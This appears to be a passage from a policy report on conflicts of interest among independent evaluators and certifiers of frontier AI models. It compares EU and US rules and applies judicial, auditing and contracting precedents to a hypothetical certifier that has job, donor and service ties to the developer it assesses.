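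The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Its powers to enforce the rules on these models took effect in August 2026. The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Many of them may come from a scientific panel whose members publicly declare their interests. The Act also requires the Commission's AI Office to prevent and manage "potential conflicts of interest" on the panel.

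Under this arrangement, the developer doesn't choose its assessor, but the Commission would have to decide whether the arrangement rules out experienced evaluators such as Apollo, which charge the developers they assess.

| Instrument | Status | Banned ties | Disclosed ties | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None | None, only the extent of outside evaluation | Developer |
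| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Proposed | Financial interest in either direction; pay tied to results | Conflicts of audit staff | Developer chooses; attorneys general can sue it |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Proposed | Conflicts "as defined by regulations" | Funding sources and revenue | Under Secretary licenses; developer chooses |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced; under revision | Pay tied to the outcome | None reported | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department |
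| EU AI Act, Article 31 | In force for notified bodies | Economic ties to the provider or its competitors; consultancy | None specified; the body documents its safeguards | National authority approves; provider usually chooses |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Ties that would make an evaluator not independent | None specified | Developer |
| EU AI Act, appointed experts | In force | Dependence on any AI provider | Panel members' interests | European Commission |

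### Who should choose and pay

Most of these rules let the developer choose its assessor, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors before the experiment there. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms of engagement make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit roles.

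These measures could start without a new public agency. The objection is that they reduce the developer's influence but don't remove it, since a company can still choose the more lenient of two auditors that accept the standard terms. Cooling-off periods would also shrink an already small pool of experts, and some who had to wait might not come back.

The Institute for Law & AI has made a case for relying on insurers instead of hired verifiers. An insurer that must pay for a disaster has a reason to estimate its probability correctly. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of insured damage. The insurer should charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected loss. If it charges only $2 million to please the developer, it loses $8 million a year on average. An equally lenient hired verifier would keep its fee and, under the FRONTIER Act, would usually be immune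 from claims.

That incentive weakens if the damage is greater than the insurer can pay. An insurer with only $200 million to pay claims would go bankrupt in the disaster, so its own expected loss would be just $2 million a year, and it would lose nothing by charging the lenient price. This could happen with frontier AI. Insurers also have no long record of AI catastrophes to estimate the odds from, and they care only about harm they can be made to pay for. For the incentive to work, insurers would need reserves large enough for a catastrophe, and developers would need to be legally liable for the harm and required to insure against it. An insurer can also have conflicts of interest if it owns shares in the developer or sells it other policies.

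Another possibility is pooled funding, in which developers would pay into a common fund and a regulator or independent board would use it to pay evaluators and assign them to companies. An evaluator that wrote a harsh report would then not depend on the company it had criticised for its next job. This option is closest to what worked in Gujarat, but the regulator there had many auditors to assign. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, so a random choice might send a specialist in model behaviour to judge a company's cybersecurity. Developers may also resist giving their secrets to an evaluator they did not choose, and they would have good reason to lobby whoever controlled the fund.

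Credit rating agencies are an example of how hard such a change can be to enact. In 2010, after agencies had given high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate some new securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never created the board. Pooled funding would leave other ties in place, since an evaluator paid by the fund could still want a job at the developer.

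A regulator could get some of the benefit by letting developers choose their regular assessor but appointing a different one itself for occasional checks. The FRONTIER Act might allow this, because its clause on extra assessments lets the Under Secretary require a report from "a licensed IVO", which need not be the one the developer hired. The bill does not settle who would pay for the report.

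## Applying the legal tests to the certification of a frontier model

Suppose Congress has passed something like the FRONTIER Act, and a licensed certifier has found a developer's safety plan adequate. Reporters then discover that the certifier's lead assessor was discussing a job with the developer during the last weeks of the assessment. They also learn that the certifier's largest donor owns shares in the developer. The certifier also sells the developer other testing services, and the safety plan cites some of that testing as evidence. Nobody has found an error in the assessment. American law has several tests for deciding whether the certificate should remain valid, but courts and regulators devised most of them for other professions.

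### Which rules would bind a private certifier

The reasonable-observer test comes from a statute about federal judges, *Sullivan* interprets a criminal defendant's right to a lawyer, and the SEC's Rule 2-01 covers accountants who audit companies. For an AI certifier these are only analogies, though a regulator could copy any of them. The federal contracting rules would apply to the certifier if a federal agency hired it, but here the developer does. The FRONTIER Act would apply directly, but Congress has not passed it.

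The Constitution's Fifth Amendment might also apply. It forbids the federal government to take away anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, but it does not normally cover private organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that a private body can count as part of the government if Congress created it by statute to pursue government objectives and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A certifier that merely holds a licence would not meet that test.

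Due process can also apply when the government hands some of its power to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the coal, in agreement with more than half of the miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court's main reason was that the law gave some companies power over their competitors.

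In *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), the D.C. Circuit extended this reasoning to Amtrak, the national passenger railway. A 2008 law required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly write performance standards for passenger trains. Amtrak competes with freight railways for scarce track, and freight railways that delayed its trains risked an investigation and penalties payable to Amtrak. The Supreme Court had already ruled that Amtrak was a government body, but the appeals court held that even a government body may not regulate its competitors if it is self-interested. The court found Amtrak self-interested because Congress had told it to maximise its revenue.

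The Railroad Administration was not an adequate check on Amtrak, because an arbitrator could settle any disagreement in Amtrak's favour. According to Justia's *Association of American Railroads v. DOT* (2018), the court later solved this by striking out the arbitration clause, so that standards could take effect only with a neutral agency's approval.

AI certifiers do not usually compete with the developers they assess, so these cases matter most when a rival developer owns or funds the certifier. Due process is also much better at protecting developers from a harsh certifier than at protecting the public from a lenient one, because it protects only those whom the government restricts. The developer in the hypothetical case got the answer it wanted, so it was not restricted. Members of the public might suffer if the model is unsafe, but they would struggle to argue that a lenient certificate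 deprived them of liberty or property.

### Reporting and deciding

In *American Railroads*, the D.C. Circuit declined to rely on *Tumey* and *Ward*, the cases about Ohio's mayors, explaining that due process is stricter for people who decide individual cases than for people who write general rules. A certifier whose refusal can stop a release acts like a judge, because it applies a standard to one developer's facts and its decision binds that developer. A certifier that only reports is more like an expert witness, because someone else weighs the report and decides.

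Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would only report its findings. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone could suspend the model. The Supreme Court accepted a similar division of labour in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private nonprofit helped calculate what telecoms carriers must pay into a federal fund, but a federal agency set the amount. The Court thought it enough that the nonprofit's recommendations needed the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". By that reasoning, the Secretary would formally hold the power to suspend a model, but if the Secretary followed every IVO recommendation, a developer would have as much reason to worry about a biased IVO as about a biased judge.

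The law is less settled when a private decision takes effect at once and an agency can only review it afterwards. Two appeals courts disagree about a private authority that investigates and fines people in thoroughbred racing. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit ruled the authority's enforcement power unconstitutional in June 2026. One reason was that penalties apply immediately unless an official suspends them. The Sixth Circuit thought later review by the Federal Trade Commission was enough to uphold the law, at least against a challenge to the law as a whole. According to the Congressional Research Service, parties in both cases have asked the Supreme Court to step in.

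A law that let a private certifier block a release, with an appeal to an agency afterwards, would raise the same dispute. It could also face an objection under the Appointments Clause. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that courts should ask whether a body holds government power, not whether it is private. If courts accepted this argument, the directors of a certifier with binding authority might have to be appointed the way federal officers are.

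### Three ties and five tests

The table applies each test to the finished certificate.

| Test | Would it bind the certifier? | Assessor's job talks | Donor's shares | Other testing services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable observer | No, only an analogy | Disqualify | Disqualify if the certifier depends on the donor | Disqualify unless the sales are trivial |
| *Sullivan* | No, only an analogy | Certificate stands without proof of an effect | Certificate stands without proof of an effect | Certificate stands without proof of an effect |
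| Rule 2-01 | No, only an analogy | Disqualify under the general test | Not on the list; general test decides | Disqualify, because the certifier is checking its own work |
| Contracting rules | Only if a federal agency hires it | Officer must resolve, probably by replacing the assessor | Officer must investigate and may find it minor | Officer must mitigate, or the agency must waive |
| FRONTIER Act (IVO) | Yes, if enacted | Depends on regulations not yet written | Could cost the certifier its licence | Could cost the certifier its licence |

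The best precedent on the job talks comes from the military commissions at Guantanamo Bay. While Judge Kirk Waits was presiding over the case of Nashwan al-Tamir, he applied to the Justice Department to become an immigration judge. The lead prosecutor in the case was a lawyer from that department. Waits never got an interview, but in *In re al-Tamir* (2021) the government conceded that he should have withdrawn from the case when he applied. If a failed application disqualifies a judge, active job talks should disqualify a lead assessor under the same test.

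*Sullivan* gives the opposite result because nobody has shown that the talks changed the assessment. However, a challenger would only have to show that the assessor had dropped a reasonable test because of the talks, even if nobody knew what the test would have found or had found an error in the certificate. The certifier's internal messages would therefore matter more than the accuracy of its report.

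The donor's shares are the hardest tie to classify. Rule 2-01 covers shares that belong to the audit firm, its staff and their families, but not those of donors, because accounting firms don't rely on donations. Under the general test, the answer would depend on the amounts. A reasonable outsider would worry if the donor supplied 60% of the certifier's budget and had a large part of their fortune in the developer, but most would not if the donor supplied 5% and owned a few of the developer's shares through a pension.

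The other testing services are easier to assess. The certifier has judged a safety plan that relies partly on the certifier's own tests, so it has a reason not to find fault with them. Auditors may not check their own work in this way, and federal contracting officers would treat the arrangement as a standard case of impaired objectivity.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the person discussing a job with the developer would probably be the one who must certify that the IVO has no conflicts of interest.

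The tests disagree mostly because they were made for different situations. Judges and auditors serve people who must rely on them but cannot check their reasoning, and both are usually easy to replace at the start. *Sullivan* deals with a prisoner who raised no objection during the trial and wants to undo it afterward. Contracting officers are buying a service, so they can bargain over safeguards or hire someone else. An AI certifier is most like a company auditor, because the public depends on its opinion and never sees most of the evidence. But a regulator that copied only the auditors' fixed list would miss the job talks and the donor.

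### One person's tie and the whole organisation

Recusal could remove only the conflict created by the lead assessor's job talks. If the certifier assigned a new assessor, the donor would still own the shares and the developer would still be a customer, so the new assessor would face the same pressures. To end those conflicts, the certifier would have to stop selling the services and replace the donor's funding.

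The assessor's job talks may taint the whole organisation, depending on the assessor's role. Al-Tamir also complained about Matthew Blackwood, a legal adviser who served three successive judges in the case. Blackwood drafted rulings and met prosecutors privately about classified evidence. While doing this work, he applied for many government jobs, in August 2018 accepted one as a federal prosecutor, and stayed on the case for several more months.

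The court in *al-Tamir* observed that judges' law clerks ordinarily have to withdraw from a case only when they receive or accept a job offer, because judges make the decisions. It refused to disqualify the judges Blackwood had served. The ruling does not establish that Blackwood behaved properly, because al-Tamir had to show a "clear and indisputable" right to relief. The court had some concerns that Blackwood had not told his judges about the job search, and it left open whether any conflict he had would have counted against them.

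A lead assessor who signs the report is like the judge. A junior tester who has applied for a job with the developer is more like a clerk, and moving the tester to another project would usually be enough to resolve the conflict. But job titles can be misleading, because a junior engineer who chooses which attacks to try on the model may influence the result more than the partner who signs the report.

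The rules for company auditors are stricter, and can disqualify a whole firm if certain partners own even one share in the client. That makes sense for shares, which a firm can check before accepting a client. Unless a certifier had no system for finding out about its staff's job applications, disqualifying it over one would be excessive, because people apply for jobs privately and at short notice.

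The FRONTIER Act does not say whether an employee's conflict counts as the IVO's own. It would, however, require subcontractors to meet the same conflict rules as the IVO for the work they did, and the IVO would remain responsible for that work. An IVO could therefore give the part of an assessment that involved its own tests to a specialist without a conflict, but not to a company with the same ties.

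### Before the work, during it and after release

Most of these problems are easy to solve before the work starts. The certifier can appoint a different lead assessor, and the developer can buy its other tests elsewhere. The donor's conflict takes longer to resolve, but the regulator can at least find out how much money is involved. Nobody needs to predict whether the assessor would be lenient. Under *Wheat*, a court can keep a lawyer out of a trial because of a serious potential for conflict. Replacing an assessor doesn't interfere with anything as important as a defendant's choice of lawyer.

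If the assessment takes ten weeks and the job talks begin in week six, the certifier should replace the assessor immediately and have someone else redo the work from that week on. The appeals court used a similar cut-off in an earlier Guantanamo case, when it cancelled every order a judge had issued after applying for a job at the Justice Department.

In *al-Tamir*, the court accepted a more flexible remedy. A new judge would reconsider from scratch any ruling by Waits that al-Tamir named, along with any later ruling that al-Tamir believed Waits had influenced, even if he could not prove the influence. Al-Tamir wanted the court to dissolve the commission instead, but the court thought fresh review was enough because it would happen before trial and the new judge would owe no deference to the old rulings.

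Al-Tamir objected that nobody can reconsider a decision that a judge never made. The court replied that cancelling the orders in the earlier case had the same limitation. This is a bigger problem in AI evaluation, where a lenient assessor can do the most damage by leaving out a test. The replacement assessor therefore has to reconsider the choice of tests as well as the results.

The regulator, rather than the developer, should decide which judgments to redo. Al-Tamir could keep any rulings that had gone in his favour, which was fair because he was the one Waits's bias might have hurt. A developer with the same choice would keep every lenient judgment, and leniency mainly endangers the public.

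The hardest situation arises when, as in the invented case, the ties come to light after the developer has released the model. It is unclear who could complain. The developer knew about both the job talks and the testing contracts and has no wish to complain. Users and bystanders have an interest in the truth but lack the evidence. A certifier that lost the contract might know more, and could complain as losing bidders do in federal contracting. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no procedure for any of them to challenge a certificate because of a conflict. A regulator could accept complaints from anyone but require what the contracting courts call hard facts, such as dated emails about the job.

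If a complaint succeeds, a fair rule would mark the certificate as under review and give an unconflicted certifier a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to repeat the affected work. The certificate would lapse unless the new certifier confirmed it. The FRONTIER Act would make this review easier by requiring IVOs and developers to keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years. Cancelling the certificate automatically would discourage people from hiding their ties, but it would be less fair because it would punish minor ties as severely as serious ones. Letting the certificate stand unless someone proves that the ties had an effect, as in *Sullivan*, would be worse still, because it would reward the certifier for hiding them.

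This remedy is weaker than the one in *al-Tamir*, because people would be using the model during the review. If the original assessment concerned something as dangerous as biological weapons, 60 days might be too long.

If the certificate lapses, the developer does not necessarily have to withdraw the model. A conflict of interest makes the certificate less informative without making the model more dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would not need a favourable report to keep a model on the market. The Secretary could suspend the model only in response to an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. A tainted certificate is not itself evidence of such a risk, so the government's realistic response would be to order another assessment.

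A stricter law might make the certificate a condition of release. Withdrawing the model at once would then hurt hospitals or businesses that had built it into their work in good faith. The regulator could let existing uses continue during the review while barring new ones. This would not work if the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because anyone could keep a copy. Conflict rules should therefore be strictest before such a release, since there may be no useful remedy afterwards.

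### If no other certifier is available

Suppose no other organisation is qualified to assess the model. A judge in a comparable position could rely on the rule of necessity, but the rule would excuse fewer of the certifier's conflicts. The certifier may have another employee who can lead the assessment, in which case necessity would not justify keeping the one who wants a job at the developer. Necessity also does not require the certifier to keep selling other services. The rule might excuse the donor's shares if the certifier could not survive without the donor's money.

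Necessity is also a weaker argument for allowing a conflicted certifier than for allowing a conflicted judge. If no judge may hear a lawsuit, the parties never get a decision. A developer can often wait to release a model until a second certifier has trained its staff or a government testing centre is free. The harm from waiting, including the loss of whatever good the model would have done, has to be compared with the harm from relying on a biased assessment.

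In the earlier break-even example, releasing the model without assessment has an expected cost of $50 million (5% × $1 billion). An unbiased assessor who finds 80% of dangerous flaws reduces this to $10 million, if the developer fixes everything the assessor reports. A biased assessor who finds just as many flaws but reports only half of them still reduces it to $30 million.

If the developer would otherwise release the model with no assessment, even an assessor who is certain to be biased is better than none. If the developer would otherwise wait for an unbiased assessor of equal skill, using the biased one adds $20 million to the expected harm, so it is justified only if earlier release is worth at least that much. The calculation also assumes that the certificate doesn't make anyone careless, but a hospital that would have tested the model itself might not bother once it sees one. It would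 therefore be safer to publish the conflicted assessor's findings as a report rather than as a certificate.

A waiver could allow the assessment to go ahead. A regulator, not the developer, should issue it, and it should describe the conflict, explain how the regulator searched for alternatives, and set an expiry date. A waiver makes a named official responsible for accepting the risk, but it does not reduce bias. Making an official responsible is useful mainly if someone later checks whether the official was right.

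The FRONTIER Act has no clause for waivers or necessity, so a broad definition of conflicts could stop the only qualified IVO from signing its report. The Act does allow for a shortage of licensed IVOs, since the duty to hire one would begin only after the government had licensed an IVO with the capacity to take on work. The regulations could exempt conflicts that the Under Secretary had reviewed and mitigated. The Government Accountability Office's annual report on the number and capacity of IVOs would help show when this exemption was no longer needed.

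A second reviewer would help, although by assumption no one else can do the whole job. Several specialists might each be able to check one part, such as the tests for hacking or deception. The regulator should hire them itself and let them choose some of their own tests.

### Ties that favour refusal

So far the ties have all given the certifier a reason to be lenient. Now suppose it has found the safety plan inadequate, and its largest donor owns shares in a rival developer. The rival might gain customers if this model is delayed, so the donor could profit if the certifier refuses to certify it.

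A reasonable observer would be about as suspicious of this tie as of the original one. The auditors' list in Rule 2-01 covers ties to the audited company but not to its competitors, so the rule might not cover this tie, although its general test could still apply. The federal contracting proposal of January 2025 mentions contractors that review a competitor's products. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could also lose its licence over this tie.

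If the refusal could stop the release, the developer could also cite *Carter Coal* and *American Railroads* to argue that the government had given a competitor's backer power over its business. The argument would be strongest if the competitor controlled the certifier, and weaker if the backer were a donor who had no say in the assessment.

A commitment to slowing AI is different, because the person who holds it need not gain anything from a refusal. The D.C. Circuit drew this distinction in *American Railroads* by contrasting Amtrak's financial interest with an earlier case about prejudgment. In that case, a Federal Trade Commissioner had publicly called for limits on television advertising aimed at children before the commission proposed them. The court let the commissioner take part, holding that disqualifying someone from writing general rules required clear and convincing evidence of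 "an unalterably closed mind" on the critical questions.

Officials who decide individual cases have less freedom. An earlier ruling asked whether a disinterested observer might conclude that the agency had partly judged the facts of a particular case before hearing it. That is the better test for a certifier that can stop a release. An assessor who has written that AI companies should slow down has expressed a view on policy, but has prejudged the case if they have also written that this developer's next model will certainly be unsafe. An assessor who has pledged to oppose every new frontier model has also prejudged the case, even if the pledge does not name this model.

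Two Supreme Court cases about optometrists help distinguish an interest from an outlook. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Court found a violation of due process because members of a state optometry board might benefit personally from its action against other optometrists. In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), Texas reserved most seats on its board for members of a professional association that excluded many commercial optometrists. The Court upheld the arrangement and said that commercial optometrists had no constitutional right to a board that sympathised with them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer has no right to a certifier that shares its enthusiasm for rapid progress.

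Excluding everyone who worries about AI would also create a bias, because it would remove many of the people who have chosen to study its dangers and leave the work to people who think the dangers are small. A fairer rule would treat a public commitment to speeding AI up the same as one to slowing it down, and would disqualify an assessor with either commitment only for prejudging the model or the developer. If a donor's grant to an assessor depends on finding serious risks, the commitment has become a financial interest, and the stricter rules for money should apply.

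The same definition of a conflict can apply whether an evaluator is biased for or against a developer, even though mistakes against the developer are more likely to be corrected. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that received a provisional suspension order could request a hearing within ten days and get a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A developer also has the money and technical knowledge to expose a weak argument for stopping its model. When a certifier is too lenient, nobody with comparable resources has a reason to appeal, so a regulator that can repeat only a few assessments should choose mostly favourable ones.
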